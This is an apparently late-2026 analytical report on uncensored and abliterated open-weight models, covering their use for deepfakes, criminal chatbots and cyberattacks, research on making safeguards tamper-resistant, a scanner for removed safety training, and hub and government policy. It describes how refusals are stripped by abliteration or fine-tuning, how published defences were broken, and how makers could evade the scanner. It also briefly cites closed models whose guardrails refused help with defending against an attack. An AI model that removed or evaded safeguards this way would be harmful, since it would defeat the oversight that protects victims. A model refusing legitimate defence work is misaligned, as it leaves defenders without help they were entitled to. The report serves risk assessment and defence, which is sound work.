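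Civitai later banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors, but users had already saved many of them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users reposted more than 5,000 on Hugging Face.

The best evidence of what people want from image tools comes from an experiment by the research group AI Forensics, described in *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026). The group put image-editing demos on Hugging Face for a week and logged what people asked for, but returned an error message instead of a picture. Of 1,081 distinct requests, 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, nearly always a woman, and 6.7% (about 53) targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of all requests involved recognisable people, such as politicians and film stars, which suggests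 that most targets are not famous.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they didn't advertise the demos as sexual, but that is doubtful. To protect privacy, they didn't record who sent each request, so a few people repeatedly rewording failed requests could account for many of them. People with ordinary photographs to edit also have plenty of better-known tools. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the people in the pictures were real.

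In one test, seven of nine image-editing models undressed the person in an AI-generated picture when asked plainly. The nine were chosen for their prominence, not because anyone had altered them. These models take the victim's likeness from the uploaded photograph, so they don't need a custom add-on file. Most victims aren't famous, and image editors without safeguards may harm them more than anything hobbyists have trained.

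### Uncensored models in criminal services

The most detailed study of uncensored language models is *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, by Zilong Lin and three colleagues. To trace these models, they mapped 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets from Hugging Face, linking each one to any others made from it. They then trained a neural network on 2,436 models, half known to be uncensored and half known not to be, and used it to classify the rest. The network relied on each model's description and on the models and datasets linked to it.

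Lin and colleagues tested 84 of 11,598 identified uncensored models. The 84 models complied with 69% of harmful prompts on average, compared with 23% for 22 models with safety training.

That total includes models that never had safeguards. The five most downloaded are unmodified models from the French company Mistral and the research group EleutherAI, and the top one had almost 20 million downloads, so the download figures are a poor measure of hobbyists' influence. The criminal chatbot WormGPT reportedly ran on EleutherAI's GPT-J, so its makers would not have had to remove any safeguards.

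To connect models with actual services, the researchers found 188 web apps that advertised uncensored text generation. They identified the models behind 65 of them, using settings pages, users' discussions and network traffic. Fifty-two of the 65 used at least one uncensored open-weight model. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code.

This is good evidence that particular models power particular services, but weaker evidence of harm. Lin and colleagues count sexual role-play and storytelling as cybercrime, though much of it is probably lawful fiction. Without those categories, the number of malicious apps falls from 43 to 10, and some customers of those 10 may be security testers. Also, 71% of the 52 apps offered closed or safety-trained models as well, so their output did not necessarily come from the uncensored one.

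Two security professionals checked candidate programs on GitHub by hand and found 229 that used uncensored models. They judged 14 (6%) to be malicious, all of them for sexual role-play or storytelling. In the 10a Labs survey, GPT-5 had classed 25% as malicious, and the lower share found by hand is another reason to treat that figure cautiously.

The researchers also searched three criminal forums and found 32 listings that named uncensored models. Twenty promoted apps, and in the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a private substitute for paid criminal chatbots. So at least some criminals want these models and help one another use them. The listings don't show that the models worked or that anybody lost money, and sellers on criminal forums have an incentive to exaggerate.

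The study's most troubling case is Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service with over 14,000 active users. It ran quantised copies of two uncensored Dolphin models under its own names, and Lin and colleagues identified them from users' discussions. They cite a 2024 press report that hacked data from the service contained prompts describing child sexual abuse. But subscribers on higher tiers could also choose GPT-4 or DeepSeek-R1, so it isn't certain which model received any given request.

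### Terrorist plots

Tech Against Terrorism, which ran the pilot test of how readily models assist terrorists, also tracks real incidents. By July 2026 it had recorded more than 30 cases in which someone used AI for operational help with a plot or attack. These cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths.

These cases involve much graver harm than the forum listings, but their link to hobbyists is much weaker. The published totals don't separate modified models from others, so they don't show whether any of the attackers used one. They also don't show how much the AI contributed, and some of the attackers would presumably have killed people without it.

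The organisation itself warns that arrests and prosecutions are a lagging indicator. They reflect what people did months or years earlier and include only cases that led to a charge. Hobbyists began publishing far more uncensored models in November 2025, so many people who have used them for serious crimes may not have appeared in court yet.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

For much of 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helps organisations defend themselves against hacking, warned of attacks that had not yet happened. In September, software makers were issuing fixes at a record rate, but Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that attacks had not risen comparably. On November 3 the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents. Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented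 rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that experts had still not seen exploitation increase in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws.

Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's explanation that attackers had adopted software that lets AI agents carry out much of a hacking attempt by themselves. Security testers had originally used this software for defence. Attackers combined it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to models that companies host. One of these programs was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

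The NCSC's explanation implicates open models, but not necessarily modified ones. Martin does not say how much is due to open models and how much to resold access, and does not mention uncensored copies. An earlier NCSC forecast also included both commercial and open-source models, expecting most hacking groups to use or repurpose existing ones.

Attackers may not have needed uncensored copies, since the original GLM-5.3 had refused nothing in Irregular's scenarios. It also never refused in an exercise at Epoch AI, whichever company hosted it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how the team had the model study security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, at about $1,000 of computing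 each.

The $1,000 figure is somewhat misleading, because the team spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preparation and earlier tests. A similar sum spent on Google's Chrome produced no successful attack. The attacks on the newest Firefox versions also depended on another, unpublished flaw, which Firefox's makers have since fixed. Still, the exercise shows that the original GLM-5.3 can do work that once took considerable expertise, though it isn't evidence that any criminal has used the model this way.

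Security companies also worry about modified models. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, told Stokel-Walker that abliterated models were "certainly problematic". He had said at a conference the same month that leading capability was now available to anyone "regardless of intent, with no guardrails". These concerns about what attackers can get are reasonable, but Kurtz's remarks don't include an example of an attack that depended on a modified model.

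### Lambert's second thoughts

A few weeks before the end of October, Nathan Lambert argued that predictions of disaster from open-weight models were proving wrong. GLM-5.3 was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and its weights had been public for over a month, yet there was "little public evidence that much has changed". He thought the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April. He expected more incidents, but as "an acceleration" rather than "a step change in risk".

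Lambert (2026) returned to this claim on October 30 in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. By then, the month was being called "Black October" after a run of critical vulnerability disclosures, and hackers were suspected of stealing billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it". He also doubted that "fine" was the right word for a period when the software industry would have to make very expensive changes to how it works.

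Neither development is good evidence about open models. A disclosure means someone, often a defender, found a flaw and reported it. Lambert himself notes that thieves were robbing cryptocurrency companies long before this. He adds that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Someone with a working Firefox exploit still has to get people to visit the page that contains it.

The NCSC's November findings are more useful, and they support the milder half of what Lambert first wrote. Attacks did rise, so "little public evidence that much has changed" is out of date. But the NCSC also found that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that basic good practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, which looks like an acceleration. That may change, since the attacks are easy to detect now only because the software makes a lot of noise on a network, and the NCSC warns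 that future versions may be stealthier.

### Do defenders gain more from open access?

Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, thinks wide access to models with hacking skills makes people safer. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argued in July that defenders far outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check software with AI before they release it. He also thinks AI may help defenders more than attackers, since a skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organisation it wants without AI. He points out that AI that could write convincing scam messages had been available for a few years without transforming crime.

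Saxe concedes that attackers can remove an open model's safety training and fine-tune it further, making it more useful to them than a closed one. But he thinks restricting open models carries a bigger risk, because if American companies stop publishing strong weights, much of the democratic world may end up running Chinese models on its servers.

There is some evidence that strong models help defenders. According to Fasano and colleagues, defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But Anthropic had limited the model to people it trusted, so this supports giving defenders a head start more than it supports giving everyone access at once. The deeplearning.ai newsletter *When Guardrails Go Wrong* describes a case that favours Saxe's view. Users of a closed model accidentally launched a serious cyberattack, guardrails prevented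 other closed models from helping with the defence, and an open-weight model helped instead.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects attackers to gain more, at least in the short term. Defenders can't yet use AI as freely, and he doesn't think autonomous defences are mature enough to rely on. This makes sense, because a criminal loses little if an AI agent crashes the victim's network, but a hospital could lose a great deal by letting an agent reconfigure its own. The autumn's attacks fit his view better than Saxe's, since defenders already knew how to fix nearly all of the weaknesses involved but hadn't. Still, three months of attacks don't refute Saxe's argument, which is mainly about the long run.

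Even if Saxe is right, his argument supports capable open models, not uncensored ones. Defenders would lose little if every uncensored copy of GLM-5.3 disappeared, because the original does most security work when asked.

### Why missing evidence proves little

When someone commits a crime with a hosted model, police can ask the company for its records, but no such records exist when someone runs an uncensored model at home. Investigators may recover the scam email or the malware, but they can seldom tell from it which model wrote it, let alone whether anyone had removed that model's safeguards.

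Known cases therefore probably overrepresent hosted models. Suppose criminals use hosted models in 100 cases and uncensored models at home in another 100. If investigators identify the model in 30% of the hosted cases and 2% of the home cases, they will count 30 hosted cases and 2 home cases, and hosted models will look fifteen times as dangerous even if both did equal harm.

A complete absence of known cases would not be very reassuring either. If investigators trace each of n cases with probability p, the chance that they trace none is (1 − p)^n. If p is 2% and there are 50 cases, they would miss all of them 36% of the time. Someone who initially thought 50 cases and no cases were equally likely should still put the chance of 50 at about 27% after learning that investigators had traced none.

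Missing evidence is more informative when there would have been many cases to find. By the same formula, the chance that investigators would miss all of 500 cases is only about 1 in 25,000. If uncensored models were behind a large share of ordinary crime, investigators would probably have traced some of it to them. A very large attack, such as one that shut down a country's power grid, would be obvious whether or not anyone could identify the model.

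Visibility also partly explains why the evidence on deepfakes is so much stronger. People post the model files publicly and often name them after the victim. Uncensored chatbots aren't labeled with their intended victims, so harm done with them is harder to trace. Deepfakes may be the largest harm from modified models so far, but they would probably appear to be the largest even if another harm were greater.

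### What data would settle it

Investigators need to know which model a criminal used and whether the original version would have given the same help. Police who seize a computer could record the model files on it and compare them with known uncensored models. If they also recover the conversation, they could give the original the same requests several times to see how much removing its refusals mattered.

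Tech Against Terrorism could add these details to its tracker, along with whether the model ran at home or on a company's servers. Agencies such as the NCSC could publish how many attacks used each of three things: original open models, altered copies, and resold access to closed models. Attackers often run their software on rented servers, where investigators may find the model's name in the software's settings. Even a breakdown of a few dozen incidents would be more informative than anything public now.

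Researchers could also adapt the AI Forensics experiment to text by offering what looks like an uncensored chatbot and logging the requests without answering them. That would measure what people want from such models, but not what they do afterward. Companies that host uncensored models could learn more from their real customers, but Abliteration keeps no prompts or answers by default, so it would have to start collecting them.

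## Can developers make safeguards hard to remove?

Tracing harm to modified models would matter less if developers could publish weights whose safeguards were hard to remove. Refusals are easy to remove because developers add them late in training, when the model has already learned the information they are meant to withhold.

Tamper resistance is the effort it takes to remove a safeguard from a model whose weights are public. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make removal too laborious to be worth doing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the demanding goal of making removal closer in effort to retraining the whole model than to a few steps of fine-tuning.

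Hobbyist communities make safeguards harder to protect, because only one person has to remove them and share the result. If removing a model's safeguards cost $50,000, hardly any of the owners of the 1,055 accounts that 10a Labs counted would pay. But a start-up that sells uncensored models might, and everyone else could use a single shared copy. Strong protection in one model also achieves little while another developer offers an equally capable model without it.

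### Training against simulated attacks

In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues published TAR, an early method for making safeguards survive fine-tuning. The developer repeatedly simulates an attack that fine-tunes the model on harmful material, then adjusts the weights to make that attack less effective. After many rounds, harmful fine-tuning should teach the model very little.

Other methods, called unlearning, are meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. One of them, circuit breaking, changes the model's internal activity on harmful text until it no longer resembles the original, while keeping its activity on harmless text the same.

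Outside researchers later broke several of these defences, including TAR. Casper and colleagues know of no defence added after pretraining that lasted more than several hundred fine-tuning steps (updates of the weights) in such tests. The defences' inventors had often reported resistance to thousands of training examples. One likely reason is that each method trains the model against a narrow class of attacks, and a real attacker can choose a different one. The defences that held up better tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

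Defences are also hard to compare because researchers test them against different attacks and measure success differently. *TamperBench* (2026) applies the same nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, to make comparison easier.

### Keeping the knowledge out

Developers can try to keep a model from learning hazardous information in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering hazardous biology out of the training data would produce a safeguard that fine-tuning couldn't easily undo. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, varying what the filter removed.

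The first stage of the filter searched for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. In the second stage, a small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, rejected any remaining documents it rated as hazardous. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

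The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word list flagged, more than 8% of the total. Much of that was presumably harmless, but O'Brien and colleagues preferred removing too much to missing something.

The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on harmless topics that stand in for dangerous ones. The test has a serious flaw: always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. So the researchers dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

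The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the material they had tried to keep out. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best defences added after pretraining had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking. This is an advantage because many people fine-tune models for other purposes, such as writing better fiction, and they won't restore the dangerous biology knowledge by accident.

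The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of common sense, reading and 53 subjects outside biology, though removing so much text could have effects that these tests miss. The models were also weak. O'Brien and colleagues did not try to match the best models of the same size, and by the usual formula, each model took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP to train, less than a hundredth of what DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took. A larger model may learn more from the few hazardous documents that a filter misses, so it may need stricter filtering. OpenAI got a weaker result from halving gpt-oss's biology data, but this doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can still learn a great deal from half of a large dataset.

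O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data. They expected this to make the true information harder to learn later, but it gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone. In many cases it even raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. They suspect the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

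### What an attacker would need

The whole fine-tuning run, on 300 million tokens, took 17 hours on two data-centre chips and would cost about $100 at $3 an hour per chip. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a hundred fine-tuning steps can almost certainly run thousands more.

They think good training text will be harder to get. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and they estimate that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and help from experts. This is plausible for knowledge that few people have written down, but less convincing for published research, including the biology papers in their own experiment, because somebody with the right reading list could collect those cheaply. That person could also share the collection, as hobbyists now share models.

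An attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and text supplied in the prompt.

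O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the right passage, a person can too, so the model adds little. But their test supplied the right passage for each question. In a real project, someone would have to find dozens of sources, notice which ones were wrong and work out how they fit together. Human experts are better at this than novices, and Casper and colleagues suspect that a model trained on the subject would also do better than one that wasn't, though they know of no direct test on large models. If they are right, filtering would still limit a model's help with the hardest parts of the work. That protection will probably weaken as models get better at reading long documents and searching the web, and a browser already helped OpenAI's altered gpt-oss with biology.

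This weakness means that filtering hinders legitimate scientists less. A vaccine researcher could give a filtered model the papers needed for a particular job, though a model trained on the field's literature would probably be more useful.

### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

The strongest new result of 2026 builds on filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered medical documents out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, they used some of the discarded documents for one step that made medical text harder for the model to predict.

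They compared this with three other defences, including a finer filter that Rathi and Radford (2026) describe in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. It removes individual tokens, so the model can still learn from the rest of the document. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed in fine-tuning to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

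| Defence | 113 million parameters | 521 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Filtering tokens | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 0.39 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

Suppression made the medical knowledge about three times as hard to restore as document filtering did in the smallest model, and 20 times as hard in the largest. The larger advantage in the largest model is encouraging because leading models are hundreds of times larger still, but the researchers used gentler suppression for that model, so the results aren't perfectly comparable across sizes. General ability changed little. Knowledge of biology declined somewhat, but much less than medical knowledge did.

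The protection is still slight in absolute terms. Two million tokens is about 0.01% of the text the largest model saw in pretraining. A gaming card like those in the thousand-card example could fine-tune this small model on that much text in about five minutes. Glarou and Jaggi continued the fine-tuning to 0.08% of pretraining, by which point the suppressed model did no worse on medical questions than the one with token filtering.

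Ordinary filtering failed after 100,000 tokens in *DETER* but lasted for 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies measured different things. *DETER* measured how well a model predicts medical papers, which can improve greatly as the model picks up their vocabulary and style, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tested knowledge of particular facts. *Deep Ignorance* is therefore probably the better guide to how long filtering keeps specific knowledge out, and *DETER* is more useful for comparing defences.

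### Why hacking is harder to filter out

Filtering seems to work best for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. It works less well for general tendencies. When other researchers filtered toxic and harmful text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones, even after both had received safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model doesn't need rare knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request.

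Most hacking skills come from ordinary programming, though some specialist knowledge is also required. To attack a program, a model has to read the code, find a mistake and test what happens. It needs nearly the same skills to fix the mistake. A developer who removed everything useful for hacking would ruin the model as a programming assistant, and programming help is much of what customers want. Casper and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

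GLM-5.3, for example, got better at hacking through practice after pretraining, so filtering the pretraining data further would not have removed that practice.

Z.ai could have left out some of that practice. GLM-5.2, which had the same pretraining, was much worse at building exploits. OpenAI's failed attempt to improve gpt-oss suggests that hobbyists would have struggled to close the gap. Declining to train a skill may be the best way for a developer to keep an open-weight model from being used for hacking. But defenders would lose the skill too, and the protection might not last, because better general programming could bring back some of the hacking ability.

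An attacker trying to restore a model's hacking ability would get training material more easily than one trying to restore its knowledge of biology, because the model could practise on software and a computer could check the results.

### What Z.ai's delay achieved

A developer that can't make safeguards permanent can still decide when to release the weights, and to whom. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August 2026. Axios reported that during that time the company gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, and said its models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws.

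The two-week delay probably helped some defenders, but it is little time to fix software that many organisations use. The deeplearning.ai article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this delay with the lasting restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used GLM-5.3 after its release.

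KIberblick's article *GLM-5.3* points out that outsiders can't tell how much the delay improved the safeguards. The released model refused most openly harmful requests, but Z.ai hasn't published results from before the two weeks of safety work for comparison. The company's description of the model, also titled *GLM-5.3*, doesn't report any attempt to remove its refusals. Fasano and colleagues removed them, showing that such a test would have cost Z.ai very little.

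The licence also requires companies that host AI models for others and have more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a safety review by Z.ai before using GLM-5.3 commercially. This covers the largest cloud companies, which already have reputations to protect, but not a small start-up selling an uncensored copy.

### Testing removal before release

Adam Hadley proposed in CTC Sentinel that any developer of a leading open-weight model should try to remove its own safeguards before release and publish the results. If the safeguards come off and the model is highly capable, he thinks the developer should restrict the release or cancel it. He estimates that a competent team could run this test in a few weeks.

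Hadley wrote that he knew of no major open-weight release with a published test of this kind, but he had overlooked OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss. OpenAI reported a fine-tuning test, not an abliteration test, but the study still meets Hadley's description because he counts fine-tuning as a way of removing safeguards.

Casper and colleagues know of no leading open-weight model, other than OpenAI's, whose developer reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. They read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, each from a different organisation. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, none mentioned training for tamper resistance, and only OpenAI reported tampering tests. Developers may have done work they didn't publish, and the survey doesn't cover models released in 2026.

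If an ordinary model's refusals were added at the end of training, someone can almost certainly remove them. A developer would learn more by measuring what the model can do afterwards, as OpenAI did. For a model whose training data was filtered, it would be more useful to measure how much training, money and specialist data it takes to restore the missing knowledge. Developers could publish these results without explaining how to remove the safeguards.

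Developers would also have a reason to choose weak attacks, because a bad result could block a release they had already paid for. Casper and colleagues warn that without common standards, companies may build superficial safeguards that pass their own tests. Letting outsiders choose some of the attacks would make a good result more believable. Hadley's proposal also depends on developers being willing to cancel a release, which would be hard for a company whose competitors are about to publish something similar.

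## What can model hubs and governments do?

Once a developer has published a model's weights, others decide how easy it is to get altered copies. Hubs can delete the copies, companies that run them can refuse customers, and governments can require either step.

### What Hugging Face prohibits

Hugging Face bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems" and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to an archived copy of its policy in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. It also bans sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. Before uploading a model, people must take steps to minimise the risk that it could produce child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Hugging Face can delete content and close accounts, and ConductAtlas notes that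 the company may also act against content outside the listed categories.

None of these rules bans uncensored models as such. Whether an uncensored model breaks the hacking rule depends on what "designed" means. Hugging Face can hardly ban models for their abilities alone, because the original GLM-5.3 can also build exploits and Hugging Face would have to delete Z.ai's own upload.

In practice, the company seems to judge models inconsistently, by how people advertise them. The GLM-5.3 copy that it removed in October 2026 had "for offensive cyber" in its name. Stokel-Walker found that the same creator still offered an abliterated GLM-5.3 with the same name minus those words, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Other accounts still openly advertised models for offensive hacking. The makers of one said they had tested it by generating working ransomware and keyloggers,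 which record what a victim types. That is hard to reconcile with a ban on content that generates malicious code. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it removed one model and left the others.

A rule that people can satisfy by renaming a file won't stop anyone who knows what to search for. It may still help a little, since an unskilled person looking for a hacking model will find it harder to locate one whose name doesn't mention hacking.

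The rule on sexual deepfakes is much clearer, but Hugging Face has enforced it poorly too. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models with explicit filenames that reporters easily found. The company removed some after press investigations in 2025. In June 2026, Transformer found many others still up, and most of the users it had identified earlier still seemed to have accounts. The company has to search for these files itself, before journalists find them, because better wording would not fix poor enforcement.

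GitHub has a broader rule for some of the same material. It bars projects that "encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way" using AI to make nonconsensual sexual images, sexual material involving minors, or violent extremist propaganda. GitHub judges each project in context, including how it is configured and marketed. Hugging Face could apply a similar test to hacking models, which would at least cover an account that renames a model but keeps describing it as a weapon.

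### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On September 3, 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, but the deal has not closed. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on December 4 that about $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to an equity plan for retaining staff. The US Justice Department is examining whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*).

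Nvidia's chief executive promised that Hugging Face would remain open to models from every developer and would not require Nvidia's chips. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) lists safety and model evaluation among the things Nvidia could help improve, but doesn't mention content rules or uncensored models.

The agreement does not appear to have changed the written policy. ConductAtlas had recorded no change by October 21, seven weeks after the announcement, and the policy was still dated April 10, 2025. Nvidia's influence could later loosen or tighten the policy. Nvidia sells more chips when people run more models, but it also has much more to lose than Hugging Face does from a scandal or lawsuit.

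### Where action would make a difference

Acting against the people who alter models would probably achieve the least. More than a thousand accounts have done it, most of them once, and anyone can repeat the work for a few dollars. A ban on abliteration would also affect safety researchers, including Arditi's group and the Anthropic team that tested GLM-5.3.

The repackagers are a smaller group to target, since three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found. If those three had refused to handle altered models, the average altered model would have had about 1.1 copies instead of 2.4. Only about 6% of the 26,000 models that the student in Cyprus has converted are uncensored, so closing that account would also remove some 24,000 ordinary files that other people use. Asking the three accounts to skip altered models would affect lawful users far less. But much of the work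 is automatic, and other people could take it over within weeks.

Registries such as Ollama's affect what programmers use by default. If a registry delisted an uncensored model, many programmers would probably use whatever remained on the list, though they could still get the file elsewhere. Delisting would most hurt people who want the model for fiction or frank conversation and don't know how to install it by hand.

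For the largest models, the best place to act is the company that runs them for paying customers, since few of those customers could run such a model at home. heise online's *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (2026) describes how the start-up Abliteration's service helps security teams but creates new risks of misuse. A government could require such a company to check who its customers are and keep records for its most capable models. Security firms could pass that check easily. People with private but lawful questions would lose some anonymity, though the company could spare most of them by not applying the rule to its weaker models. Some hosts would move abroad, and the rule would not affect small models on home computers.

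Sites that host finished applications can judge a program's purpose more easily than a model hub can judge a model's. An app that undresses people in photographs has an obvious use, and removing it hinders almost nobody with a lawful aim. Chatbots are harder to judge. The 1,643 GitHub programs in the 10a Labs survey were mostly tiny projects, so checking them all would take a lot of work for a small reduction in harm.

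Takedowns push some material elsewhere but probably still reduce the total. Researchers counted nearly 35,000 models of real people before Civitai's ban, and 404 Media found 5,000 on Hugging Face afterward. If the counts are comparable, only about one in seven reappeared where reporters could easily find them. Others may be circulating privately, and the reposted models may have been the most popular.

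### Scanning for missing refusals

Hugging Face already scans uploads for viruses. According to the Australian eSafety Commissioner's guide *Hugging Face*, the security company Protect AI checks models for malicious code, and users can see the results before downloading. An abliterated model passes that check because abliteration changes a model's weights without adding malicious code.

Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, tested a way to look for the changed weights themselves. Messenger, who works at Google Cloud, gave each model pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, such as how to build a bomb and how to build a birdhouse. The scanner records the model's internal activity just before it would start to answer. As in Arditi's work, the difference between the two averages gives a direction. The scanner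 then measures how far apart the harmful and harmless requests lie along it:

separation = (harmful average − harmless average) ÷ typical spread within each group.

If the averages are 9 and 3 and the spread is 1.5, the separation is 4. A model with intact safety training should show a large separation between the two kinds of request. Messenger treated a separation above 3.5 as a pass, 2 to 3.5 as a warning and anything below 2 as a sign that safety training was missing. A second check compares the model with a trusted copy of the original and flags the model if the direction has turned too far or the separation has changed by 20% or more.

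The test covered 14 models with between 1 billion and 9 billion parameters. Seven were ordinary assistants, and the others were pretrained, abliterated or fine-tuned to be uncensored. When Messenger tested each model using thresholds set from the other 13, the scanner was right 10 times out of 14, or 71%. Guessing would get about half right, and with so few models the true rate could be from about 42% to 92%. The scores were also imprecise. Their 95% confidence intervals had a median width of 3.4, more than twice the distance between missing safety training and a pass.

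The scanner's success depended on how somebody had altered the model.

| Type of model | Separation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained models and Dolphin fine-tunes | 0.5 to 1.4 | Caught |
| Abliterated Llama 3.1 8B | 3.33 | Narrowly caught |
| Abliterated Gemma 2 9B | 4.54 | Missed by the first check |
| One uncensored fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B | 5.45 | Missed by both checks |

The last model complied with 97% of harmful requests but still separated them from harmless ones as clearly as a safe model does. It could apparently still recognise harm but no longer acted on it. Messenger reports that the second check catches the Gemma model. But that model's direction scored 0.84 for similarity to the original's, where 1 means identical, and the stated cut-off is 0.8. The direction alone would therefore not have identified the model, though the change in separation might have.

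The scanner also flagged an official, unmodified Mistral model. That model complied with 95% of harmful requests, so the flag was a fair warning about its behaviour, but a hub looking for models that hobbyists had modified would count it as a false alarm.

False alarms would be a serious problem on a large site. If a hub scanned 100,000 chat models, of which 5,000 were altered, a scanner that correctly classified 71% of both altered and unaltered models would flag 3,550 altered models and 27,550 unaltered ones. Only about 11% of its flags would be right, which is too few to justify deleting models on that evidence.

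Cost is less of an obstacle. A scan took 10 to 40 seconds on an A100 chip. At 25 seconds each, scanning three million models of this size would take about 21,000 hours, or roughly $26,000 at the mid-2026 rental price. Much larger models would cost more.

The scan is probably best used to help a company check that a downloaded model matches the original before installing it, or to help a hub add a warning label for a person to review. Most uncensored models already have names that identify them as uncensored, because their makers want people to find them. If hubs started deleting whatever failed the scan, makers could test their models against it first and switch to the kind of fine-tuning it can't detect.

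### What American law requires

Under an executive order of June 2, 2026, federal agencies had until August 1 to set up a voluntary system for reviewing AI models before release. They also had to develop a classified test of hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

That definition depends on hacking ability, so it could include an open-weight model. But the review may not cover the strongest open-weight models, which mostly come from Chinese companies. CAISI has announced testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It published its assessments of the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 after their release. A voluntary review also can't block a release, and it places no duty on someone who later alters the model.

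The government has much more power over hosted models. In the same month, it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models (Lambert and Xu, 2026, *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*). Anthropic could enforce the ban because it controls access. Z.ai could not do the same for GLM-5.3 even if Beijing ordered it to.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers who use more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model to publish safety information and report serious incidents. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used about a thirtieth of that, so even some developers of strong open-weight models may fall below the threshold. Hobbyists certainly do, because the law counts the computing a developer used, and editing somebody else's model takes almost none. New York's similar RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027.

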